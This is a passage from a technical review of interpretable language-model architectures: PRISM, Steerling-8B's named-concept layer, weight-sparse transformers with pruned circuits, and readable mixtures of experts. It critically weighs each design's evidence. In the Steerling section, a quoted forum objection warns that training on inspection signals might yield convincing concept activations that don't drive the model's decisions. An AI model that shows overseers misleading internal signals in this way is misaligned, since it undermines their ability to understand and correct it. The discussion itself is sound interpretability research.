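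Average accuracy rose from 40.58% to 43.30%, with most of the gain on one test, ARC-Easy. The same kind of controller gained only 0.32 points when it used features from a sparse autoencoder. This comparison favours PRISM, since the autoencoder was trained on 10 million tokens and the prototypes on 10 billion. The average excludes tests with only two possible answers because neither kind of controller helped consistently on them.

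Ley and colleagues regard the position of the prototypes as a main limitation. Because the prototypes sit at the end of the network, a reader can see that the "heat" prototype was active but not what activated it. The researchers plan to add prototypes to earlier layers, which might show this. PRISM also explains only one token at a time, while someone settling a copyright claim would want to know which documents influenced a whole passage. It is not yet known whether scores for single tokens can be combined to answer that question reliably.

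## Steerling-8B: a language model with a layer of named concepts

PRISM learned its prototypes first, and another model named them afterwards. The company Guide Labs instead started with a fixed list of 33,732 concepts, labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with them, and then trained Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to recognise them. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the base model in February, and Madsen and colleagues published their technical report in June.

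An earlier design, the Backpack language model of 2023, already built its predictions from a sum of inspectable vectors. As Gao and colleagues describe it, every word in the vocabulary has several fixed sense vectors, so "bank" might have one for money and another for rivers. A transformer reads the context and gives each sense vector vᵢ a weight αᵢ that is never negative. The last layer, W, turns the weighted sum into logits:

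ℓ = W(Σ αᵢvᵢ) = Σ αᵢ(Wvᵢ)

A sense always favours the same words, and only its weight depends on the context. A person can therefore work out what a sense does by listing those words once. But nobody names the senses in advance, and an ordinary transformer computes the weights. Steerling uses a similar sum with named concepts, and an ordinary backbone also computes their activations.

### Labelling a trillion tokens

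Madsen and colleagues found no list of concepts broad enough to cover web text, code and mathematics, so they built Atlas, a pipeline that creates such a list and applies it.

They began by splitting 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, usually about 150 tokens long. A language model from the company Mistral wrote short tags for each chunk. For a passage about the game Pokémon, the tags included "video-games", "informative" and "random-generation". In total, the model produced about 14 million different tags.

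Software then grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would end up together. About 17,000 clusters were too incoherent to keep. The Mistral model named each remaining cluster and described it in one sentence, and further rounds merged near-duplicates.

Finally, the researchers trained a smaller model to assign the concepts to new text and ran it on 11 billion chunks. Its 33,732 labels cover about 33,600 topics, 80 tones, 38 kinds of demographic reference and 8 categories related to AI alignment.

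The labels became less accurate at each step. The Mistral model also rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly each label applied to its chunk. The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50, and the smaller model's labels 2.94. On this scale, 3 means "moderately present" and 2 means only a weak connection. Human raters gave scores about 0.4 points higher on small samples, but many of the labels Steerling learned from are still loose descriptions of the text.

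### Whether people recognise the concepts

A language model can invent a fluent name for a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues also tested the names on people. For each concept they listed the words with the highest lift,

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

which is how much more often a word appears in chunks labelled with the concept than in text generally. Nine people saw only these words for 100 concepts and tried to name what they had in common. They judged the words to form a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses, found 27% borderline and called 17% incoherent.

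Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the words, without knowing where the names came from. This part covered 34 concepts.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| People in the first part of the study | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

The Atlas names scored well, and the low scores for the wrong names show that raters didn't approve every plausible name. But the study tested only whether a name fits a list of words from the labelled text. It didn't involve any part of Steerling, so it can't show that the model's variable for a concept represents that concept.

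### Writing by filling in blanks

Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time. Steerling is a masked diffusion model, trained to recover tokens that were replaced with a mask. To write, it starts with a block of 64 masks and predicts a token for each. It keeps the prediction with the highest confidence, predicts the rest again with that token in place, and repeats until the block is full.

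Tokens within a block can use information from both directions, but a block can use only earlier blocks. Like left-to-right models, the system can therefore store its work on earlier blocks instead of repeating it. Madsen and colleagues chose diffusion partly because it prepares the model for tests that remove words from the input.

### Known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual

At each position, the backbone produces a hidden state h. A small network uses h to give every known concept i an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. Another network does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels and learn to represent what the known ones leave out. Each concept also has a learned vector of the same length as h, called Kᵢ for a known concept and Uⱼ for an unknown one. The model adds these up and puts whatever is left of h into a residual, ε:

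k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ
û = Σ uⱼUⱼ
ε = h − k̂ − û

The last layer then gives token y the logit

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

where the dots multiply matching numbers and add the products. The finished model keeps only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones, so a logit is the sum of at most 160 concept contributions and a residual.

Suppose the model is filling the blank in "The doctor prescribed ___", and the possible answers include "penicillin". With invented numbers, its logit might break down like this:

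| Part | Activation | Effect of its vector on "penicillin" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: bacterial infections | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Known: formal tone | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Unknown concept 61,204 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Unknown concept 7,310 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Residual | – | – | 1.0 |
| **Logit** | | | **8.0** |

As in PRISM, the parts add up to the hidden state the backbone had already computed, so removing the concept layer from the finished model would change its text only if someone was editing the concepts. Barbiero writes out Steerling's main operations in about 30 lines of code, where one line subtracts the concept vectors from the hidden state and the next adds them back. Training sometimes drops parts of the residual, which makes the model rely more on the concepts.

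### Four losses and a supply of correct concepts

The training loss is the plain sum of four terms, all with a weight of 1:

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Language modelling | Wrong predictions for masked tokens |
| Concept | Known concepts that disagree with the Atlas labels |
| Reconstruction | The squared distance between û and what the correct known concepts leave of h |
| Independence | Correlation between the known part, k̂, and the unknown part, û |

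The concept loss has to deal with labels that apply to a whole chunk without saying which tokens express the concept. It therefore uses the probability that the concept appears at least once among the chunk's masked tokens:

P(concept c in the chunk) = 1 − Π (1 − k_c,t)

where k_c,t is the concept's activation at token t. If the activations at three masked tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 93%. But 75 tokens with activations of only 0.04 also give 95%. The loss can therefore be low even if the model hasn't worked out where in the chunk the concept occurs.

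The reported concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that Steerling detects concepts well, because almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk in its own test. Giving every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would result in a loss of about 0.0022, which rounds to the same figure.

Early in training, the model's concept predictions are unreliable, so Madsen and colleagues replace its predicted known concepts with the correct ones, every time at first and half the time by the middle of pretraining. This also reduces concept leakage, as in Koh and colleagues' independent training, but Steerling must eventually learn to work from its own predictions.

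In trial runs with a smaller model, reducing the share of correct concepts to zero during pretraining made the concepts match their names less well but didn't affect language ability. The researchers measured the match by listing the tokens that each concept's vector favours most and having the Mistral model rate from 1 to 5 how well they fit the concept's name. The rating reached about 3.7 when half the concepts were correct ones and stalled near 2.6 when the share fell to zero. The full model stops receiving correct concepts in the later stages of training, so it loses this protection against leakage before training ends. None of the four interpretability measures in the report directly tests for leakage.

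### Three ways to trace an output

Steerling offers three kinds of attribution, which differ a great deal in how much they establish.

**Input words.** Madsen and colleagues define a word's importance as the change in the logit when a mask replaces it. The system estimates this with a method called integrated gradients. It moves the word's vector in small steps from the mask's vector to its actual value, and at each step measures how sensitive the logit is to the movement:

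score = (1/S) Σ (T_word − T_mask)·∇ℓ_y, summed over S steps

The mask is a better starting point than a vector of zeros because it appeared constantly in training. But of the vectors on the path from the mask to a word, only the two ends appeared in training. Replacing the word with a mask and running the model again would avoid this problem, but it would require an extra run for each word.

The concept scores are the contributions in the logit equation, summed over the tokens of a chunk. They are exact only for the last layer.

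The system finds chunks of training data similar to a chunk of Steerling's output. A separate embedding model has turned each of the 11 billion training chunks into a vector of 1,024 numbers. For the search, Steerling averages its hidden states over the output chunk, and a small network converts the average into the embedding model's format.

This measures similarity as a second model computes it, not influence. In their definitions, Madsen and colleagues say that retrieval should reflect the language model's own representation, which is guaranteed when the same encoder is used for both prediction and search. Their working system uses two encoders, so it lacks that guarantee. In a test of the index, searching with a stored chunk's own vector returned that chunk among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This tests the search but not the conversion from Steerling's hidden states.

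### What went wrong in pretraining

The main training run used 1.2 trillion tokens and took about 21 days on 320 graphics processors. Madsen and colleagues are unusually open about the run's problems, which they tried to fix in a second stage of 150 billion tokens, called mid-training.

| Problem | Cause they identified | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from their peak | The average share of masked tokens rose from 20% to 80% during the run | Use light and heavy masking equally often |
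| Known and unknown concepts became entangled late in the run | Heavy masking coincided with fewer correct concepts | Keep both the unknown concepts and the residual independent of the known ones |
| Weak mathematics and code | Little of either in the training text | Add more of both |
| Weak response to steering, which means adding a concept's vector while the model writes | Training never included this | Four short phases of practice |

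The evidence for the first cause is good. The researchers trained two copies of the same checkpoint for 10 billion more tokens. MMLU rose from 29.8% to 41.6% with evenly spread masking and fell to 28.0% with heavy masking. In an earlier trial on a smaller model, the original schedule had looked slightly better than the alternative.

The full repair raised MMLU to 46.4% and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 14.0% to 44.4%. The entanglement came back, though, when the researchers trained the model to follow instructions:

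| After | Overlap of known and unknown concepts (lower is better) | Concept contribution | Match between names and favoured tokens (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.907 | 0.851 | 3.73 |
| Mid-training | 1.546 | 0.876 | 3.77 |
| Instruction tuning | 2.863 | 0.893 | 3.81 |

The overlap is now well above its level before the repair. If known and unknown concepts carry the same information, the way the attributions split credit between them is partly arbitrary, even though the sum is exact. Madsen and colleagues don't know why the overlap rose. They suggest that concepts may change more between an assistant's answer and the neighbouring text than between one passage of a web page and the next.

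### How much the named concepts explain

Concept contribution is the share of a prediction that doesn't come from the residual:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

Concept contribution counts both known and unknown concepts, so Steerling's 0.876 is their combined share, not the share from named concepts alone. In the "penicillin" example, the known concepts contribute 2, the unknown ones 5 and the residual 1. Concept contribution is 7/8, or 0.875, but the known concepts account for only a quarter of the total. The score would be the same if the known concepts contributed nothing and the unknown ones contributed 7.

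Madsen and colleagues report only the combined figure, not the share that comes from known concepts, which is arguably the most important number about this model.

Some unknown concepts have a recognisable meaning. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes concepts for British spelling, typing errors, broken Unicode and the word "you" in six languages. People can inspect these concepts, but they have to work out what each one means after training, much as with a sparse autoencoder's features.

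Removing the residual would raise concept contribution to 1, because predictions would then come only from the concepts. Madsen and colleagues tried this on the smaller model, and it performed much worse. Its loss was higher throughout training, and its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, where guessing would score 25%. They kept the residual because they couldn't tell how this drop in performance would grow in a larger model. Guide Labs calls the residual a "small correction term" in its description of the released software. This understates its role, since it accounts for 11% or 12% of the logit's magnitude.

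### What the matched models show about cost

The best evidence on what the concepts cost comes from the matched pairs of smaller models, which had left-to-right or diffusion backbones with between 10 million and 5 billion parameters. For each computing budget C, Madsen and colleagues estimated the lowest loss that any model size could reach, then fitted

L = a·C^α

to the results. A more negative α means that the loss falls faster as computing power grows.

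| Backbone | α, ordinary | α, with concepts | Fall in loss per tenfold compute, ordinary | With concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | −0.070 | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 11.5% | 15.3% |

Madsen and colleagues warn against reading this literally to mean that models with concepts improve faster, because the fixed concept list takes up most of the smallest models. This raises the small models' loss and makes the improvement at larger sizes look steeper than it is.

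They conclude that concepts impose a small performance penalty that stays fixed as scale increases. The data are compatible with that, but the bias they describe would also help to hide a growing penalty. They cite three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets listed for these comparisons run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²² operations, roughly 250 times the largest of these budgets, and has no matched baseline of its own size.

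A curve fitted to the small concept models predicted Steerling's loss fairly well, giving 2.61 compared with an actual loss of 2.72. That makes it easier to plan a larger model of this kind, but it doesn't show what an ordinary model would have achieved with the same training.

All four interpretability measures improved with compute. Larger models detected concepts better and kept the known and unknown ones further apart, while the match between concepts' names and the tokens they favoured depended mainly on the amount of training text. Concept contribution also rose, but Steerling scored 0.876, below the 0.915 expected from the trend in compute.

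### Against other models of its size

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling with published models that have seven or eight billion parameters. The comparison used seven tests for base models and six for instruction-tuned models. Only some of the tests were the same, so the two sets of results can't be compared.

| Model | Base model, average | Instruction-tuned, average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
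| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| **Steerling-8B** | **51.6** | **33.6** |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute, so Steerling's result is respectable. But they also differ in training text, architecture and sometimes testing method, so the table can't isolate the effect of the concepts. LLaDA, also a diffusion model, scored ten points higher as a base model, and it is unknown how much of that gap comes from its extra training.

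The researchers describe the base model as within about 10% of the others on average, which is roughly right, since the six average 57.8. After instruction tuning, Steerling scores 26% below the other five models' average of 45.4.

Steerling leads the two weakest base models only because of GSM8K, on which it scored 44.4% and they scored 13.1% and 17.4%. Without that test, it would be slightly behind both. Its mid-training included a lot of mathematics, so the lead probably reflects the training text more than the design.

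### Steering and prompting

To steer the model towards a concept, the system scales the concept's vector to length 1, multiplies it by a strength γ, and adds it to the hidden state at every masked position:

h ← h + γKᵢ/‖Kᵢ‖

It does this in every layer from a chosen one onwards. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) calls the wider approach "concept algebra" because users can add, remove and combine concepts. Combining them means adding their vectors before scaling.

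Suppression also lowers the logits of the tokens that the concept favours, by subtracting only the concept's positive effects and leaving other tokens' logits unchanged. Subtracting the negative effects too would raise the logits of tokens that the concept disfavours. With a concept for academic publishing, subtracting the full effect promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints".

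Madsen and colleagues compared steering with putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. They used 72 random concepts and had the Mistral model rate each text from 0 to 2, once for how clearly it expressed the concept and once for its quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
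|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After pretraining, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After pretraining, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but produced much worse writing. Even after the practice phases, its combined score was slightly lower than prompting's score on the unrepaired model. The researchers didn't report prompting's score after mid-training, which may well have improved it too. For most purposes, prompting seems at least as good as steering for bringing up a topic.

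In a shorter experiment, including the steering phases raised the combined score from 1.088 to 1.189, with no other difference between the two training runs. Scores on the ordinary tests barely changed. During these phases, training rewarded the model for activating the added concept and for choosing the concept's high-lift words. Good steering scores therefore show that the model learned this response, but they are weaker evidence about what the concept does when nobody adds it.

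Suppressing a concept might be more useful than amplifying one, since removing a topic's influence is more reliable than telling a model to avoid the topic. Guide Labs advertised that concept control could replace thousands of safety training examples, but the steering benchmark tested only amplification, so it does not support that claim.

### Criticism from outside the company

All these measurements come from the company that built the model. Barbiero examines the architecture but doesn't test how the trained model behaves. Madsen and colleagues also thank Barbiero for comments on their report, so this analysis isn't fully independent.

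A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises a more basic objection. It compares the concept layer to a sparse autoencoder and the concept loss to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signals people use to inspect it. A model trained this way might produce convincing concept activations that don't causally affect its decisions.

The logit equation addresses part of this objection, because changing a known concept's term changes the output by a calculable amount. But the backbone might arrive at "penicillin" through some other computation and activate "bacterial infections" only because training rewards doing so. The sum would still be exact, but the concept would describe a result the backbone had already computed. Testing for this would require experiments on the backbone, such as blocking the information behind a concept and checking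 whether the model's answers change as the concept's name implies.

Outsiders can run such experiments on the released model. They could also test whether the names matter by training a copy with shuffled labels, as researchers did with concept bottlenecks for images. That would be harder, because Guide Labs' package runs the finished model but doesn't include the training code.

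## Weight-sparse transformers: removing most connections during training

Steerling's named concepts rest on an ordinary backbone, and nobody can trace how the backbone produces them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the backbone itself easier to understand by training small language models in which almost every weight is zero, so each unit has only a few connections to follow. (This OpenAI team is separate from Gao, Meng and colleagues, who wrote the 2026 survey.)

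Training alone determines what each of these units does, whereas designers choose the meanings of neural modules and Steerling's named concepts in advance. A person or another model has to identify a unit's function after training. Any description of a unit is therefore a hypothesis, and much of the research is about how to test it.

### Training with almost every weight at zero

For every token, a transformer keeps a hidden state, which in most of these models is a list of 2,048 numbers. Each layer reads from this list and adds its output back to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons combine the numbers at a single token. In an ordinary transformer, every neuron reads from and writes to all 2,048 numbers.

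Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code written by OpenAI's GPT-4 models. After each training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if they kept two weights, 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 would become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. The next step still computed an update for each removed weight, so a weight could return if its update was large enough.

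Training starts with all the weights in use, and the number of weights allowed usually falls over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remains. A milder limit allows only a quarter of the units to be active at once.

One part of the model stays dense, a table of how likely each token is to follow the one before it. Its entries are added directly to the logits. A reader can look up any entry, and the few remaining weights don't have to store common pairs.

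### Isolating the circuit for a task

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular job. To look for circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one task, the model must choose between a single and a double quotation mark to end a string.

For each task, they attach an on–off switch to every node. A node is a neuron, a single number inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the hidden state. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text, so it stops responding to the input. The search then minimises

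task loss + c × (number of nodes left on)

where c is the price of keeping a node. The network's own weights don't change, although the method does rescale the final logits. In most comparisons the circuit has to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the correct token. The size of a circuit is the number of nonzero weights that connect its nodes.

The circuits that Gao and colleagues found passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity. A circuit is sufficient if it still does the task with everything else frozen, and necessary if freezing only the circuit ruins the model's performance.

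### How one model closes a quotation mark

The circuit that chooses a closing quotation mark, for example after the model has read `print("hello world`, has 12 nodes and nine connections.

In the first layer, two neurons respond to the opening quotation mark. One is a quote detector and is positive for both single and double marks. The other classifies the type of mark and is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

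A later attention head uses both. An attention head multiplies a "query" from the current token by a "key" from each token so far, turns the products into shares with a softmax, and returns the weighted average of the tokens' "values". In this circuit the detector supplies the key and the classifier supplies the value. With an (invented) query of 1, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Key: is it a quote? | Share of attention | Value: which type? | Contribution |
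|---|---|---|---|---|
| print | 0 | 0.7% | 0 | 0 |
| (" | 5 | 98.0% | +2 | +1.96 |
| hello | 0 | 0.7% | 0 | 0 |
| world | 0 | 0.7% | 0 | 0 |
| **Output of the head** | | | | **+1.96** |

A positive output raises the logit for a double mark. If the string had opened with a single mark, the value would be −2, the output would be −1.96, and the model would close with a single mark.

The two neurons and the head's key and value have 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which belong to this circuit. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could trace a circuit this small without knowing the task beforehand. Some but not all of the circuit's nodes keep the same meaning throughout the training text.

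OpenAI's researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Two of the three are more entangled than the third. The circuit that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string has 100 connections to the rest of the network. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that large parts of these models remain uninterpreted.

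The third circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, and understanding it allowed the researchers to predict the model's mistakes. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head triggers two brackets if the average is high enough. But the average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, while two among 40 average 0.05, the same as one among 20. The model should therefore close a long nested list with only one bracket, as if it were flat.

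The full, unpruned model did make this mistake. Adding an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. These results are better evidence than a low task loss because they involve new inputs and the full model.

### What sparsity buys and what it costs

On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted its training text about equally well.

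When Gao and colleagues kept a model's total size fixed and removed more weights, its circuits shrank but its predictions got worse. When they kept the number of nonzero weights fixed and made the model wider, its circuits shrank and its predictions improved. A wider model has more possible positions for the same number of connections, and fewer connections per neuron.

The comparison is between sparse and dense models that have the same loss but use different amounts of computing. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, including the zeros. On an H100 processor, the circuits for this do about 989 trillion operations a second and all the others together do about 60 trillion, so a program that skips the zeros loses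 most of the chip's speed.

Gao and colleagues think better software could make weight-sparse models more efficient, but they don't expect them ever to be as efficient as dense ones or to reach the level of the best systems. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still lists this as a challenge. In a forum discussion, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says that having to train a new model is a downside, but that the team accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

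### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to study an existing dense model, since nobody will run a sparse model in place of a capable dense one. They train the sparse model alongside a set of bridges, one before each attention step and one before each group of neurons. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's hidden state into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse.

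Part of the loss measures the translation error. Another part comes from mixed runs, in which one model computes the first few layers, a bridge converts its hidden state, and the other model computes the rest. The output of a mixed run should match the dense model's own output.

The researchers tested the bridge between two four-layer models, one sparse and one dense, on a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the number in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, and the bridge translated this into a change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, intended to make a line of code end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

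So the dense model uses information about quotation marks that is accessible through the bridge. These results are far from showing that it computes this information with the same circuit, and Gao and colleagues call them preliminary.

### Whether a pruned circuit describes the model

Sufficiency and necessity are weaker tests than they sound. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple stories, repeated the pruning, and compared the circuits with the models they came from. As in the OpenAI study, sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, though the difference was less clear on one of the three tasks.

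Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the "correct" next word was "is" after a sentence beginning with a man's name and "when" after one beginning with a woman's name. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The sensible task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more, but the model had no reason to learn that task, so pruning must have assembled a mechanism that the model doesn't use.

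Circuits for sensible tasks could also misrepresent the model. One attention head attended strongly to the name in the full model but spread its attention evenly over all the tokens in the pruned circuit. One node detected questions in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

The most telling experiment used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him", for Leo. In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs produced an accurate circuit. Many of these circuits used the second rule and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model was right in 81% of those cases, so it can't have relied on that rule.

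One cause may be that a transformer rescales its hidden state to a standard size before the last layer. Pruning removes most of what the nodes add to this state, and the rescaling then amplifies the rest. A few nodes that each push weakly towards the right word can determine the prediction. Preventing this amplification made the circuits much larger. They also generalised better in one model but worse in another, so the rescaling isn't a full explanation.

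The models were small, and Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero instead of to their average, which may have made the circuits less faithful. The results weaken the figure of 16, which depends entirely on automatic pruning, but they don't refute the account of the quotation-mark circuit, which Gao and colleagues checked with separate interventions. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, though not necessarily sparse training itself, and that someone should repeat the size comparison with a better method.

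Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits don't meet a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. It replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with its value from another random text, which disturbs the network more than a constant average does. It also swaps the values of a relevant node between any two inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, neither change should matter. A commenter on Drori's post suggests another test, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which discarded nodes to switch off. A circuit that works only because the effects of certain deletions happen to cancel out would fail this test.

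### Describing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study when a single nonzero weight matters across ordinary text, without choosing a task or pruning a circuit.

Their software sets the weight to zero and records how much the model's predictions change at each token. It shows the most affected passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. For one weight in the OpenAI model, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

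To score a rule, the software removes the weight everywhere and then restores it only where the rule applies:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

A second score, called inverse, measures the same recovery when the weight is restored only where the rule does not apply. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves 0.0001 of that rise, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves 0.0008, inverse is 0.2. The rule's overall score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, here 0.8, and the passing score is 0.75. A rule that covers more than half of all tokens fails automatically, since it would recover most of the effect without being informative.

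A rule could also fit only the text it came from, so the researchers tested the rules again on new text. The strictest test used ten new samples and required a reliably high average.

| Model | Weights that pass, same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
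| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, 12% to 31% of the sparse models' weights have a single short description of when they matter, but that range matches none of these columns. The last column is the safest to rely on. The two models trained on stories make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture. By the strict test, the sparse one has about six times as large a share of describable weights as the other, and it has far fewer nonzero weights to describe.

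Some of the descriptions give more detail than a label for a whole neuron. For example, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero inputs, and which of them matter depends on whether the number has one, two or three digits. The method can miss weights whose role depends on wider context. A weight in the quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token and 0.83 when they could also use tokens up to eight positions back.

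Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that a good rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes. Most of the sparse models' nonzero weights still have no valid description. The figures vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, although the order of the four models stays the same.

### Adding sparsity to a finished model

Other researchers try to get sparse connections without the computation needed to train a sparse model from scratch. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a finished model's attention sparse while keeping its original loss. The computation for a task is then concentrated in a few attention heads and connections, though the paper warns against treating these as complete explanations.

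Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a dense weight matrix W by a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so researchers can switch it off and test it like a node in a sparse model. The method matched the fidelity of strong alternatives with less than 1% of their data. At equal fidelity, it usually needed fewer connections to pass the tests of sufficiency and necessity.

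Yan and colleagues applied it to Qwen3.5-27B, which is far larger than any of the weight-sparse models, but replaced only one of its matrices. In GPT-2 Small they replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices, after some fine-tuning to stop the errors from adding up. The method is closer to post-hoc explanation, because the original model was not trained to have these units. The same doubts about whether sufficiency and necessity are enough also apply to its circuits.

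### Mixtures of experts built to be read

A mixture of experts achieves sparsity with less compute, because its router skips whole blocks of weights. But with only a few large experts, each one has to handle many unrelated things. *MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives every layer 262,144 very small experts.

Storing that many experts separately would take too much memory, so Monet builds them from halves. In one version, a layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves. Any first half can be combined with any second half, which gives 262,144 experts. One expert responded mostly to chemical formulas, although some of its strongest responses were to "Formula F2", apparently the name of a recipe.

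Park and colleagues trained ordinary Llama-style models on the same amount of text as baselines. These are the averages over eight multiple-choice tests, for the better of Monet's two versions:

| Size, ordinary / Monet | Ordinary | Monet |
|---|---|---|
| 770M / 850M | 46.3% | 45.3% |
| 1.3B / 1.4B | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| 3.8B / 4.1B | 52.0% | 51.1% |

Monet loses a point or less, at sizes well beyond any reached by training with sparse weights. It is less certain whether its experts are easier to understand. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested several designs on records of chess games, where researchers know the true state of the board after every move. They measured how well single units detect facts about the board (coverage) and how well the units together reconstruct the board.

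| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, like GPT-2 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, better version | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Switch, an ordinary mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Monet did worse than the dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect that its experts can't work independently because they share halves. Their design, MoE-X, has only eight experts and makes the activity inside each one sparse. It sets negative activations to zero and sends each token to the experts it predicts will have the fewest active neurons. Zeroing negative activations accounts for most of the gain, raising the reconstruction score from 0.734 to 0.829 without the special router.

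On ordinary text, MoE-X was about as good as Switch. The smaller version had slightly worse perplexity than Switch (19.42 against 18.36), and the larger version had slightly better perplexity (14.78 against 15.43). Switch also came close to MoE-X on coverage, although it was not designed to be readable. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) likewise found that experts in ordinary mixture-of-experts models combine fewer concepts than dense layers do. It describes these experts as specialists in narrow linguistic tasks rather than broad subjects, which may help explain why most of the subject groups that Salomone and colleagues tested in Command A+ failed.

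An expert that seems to have one meaning may have another when active alongside other experts. A commenter on *Interpretable by Construction*, a status report from a researcher building on Monet, gives the example of two units that mean "dog" and "cat" when active alone but "bird" when active together. Inspecting each unit separately would not reveal the "bird" meaning. The researcher plans to look for such combinations, and says the models, all with under a billion parameters, have not yet reached the goal of single-concept experts.

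## Whether inspectable designs must lose accuracy

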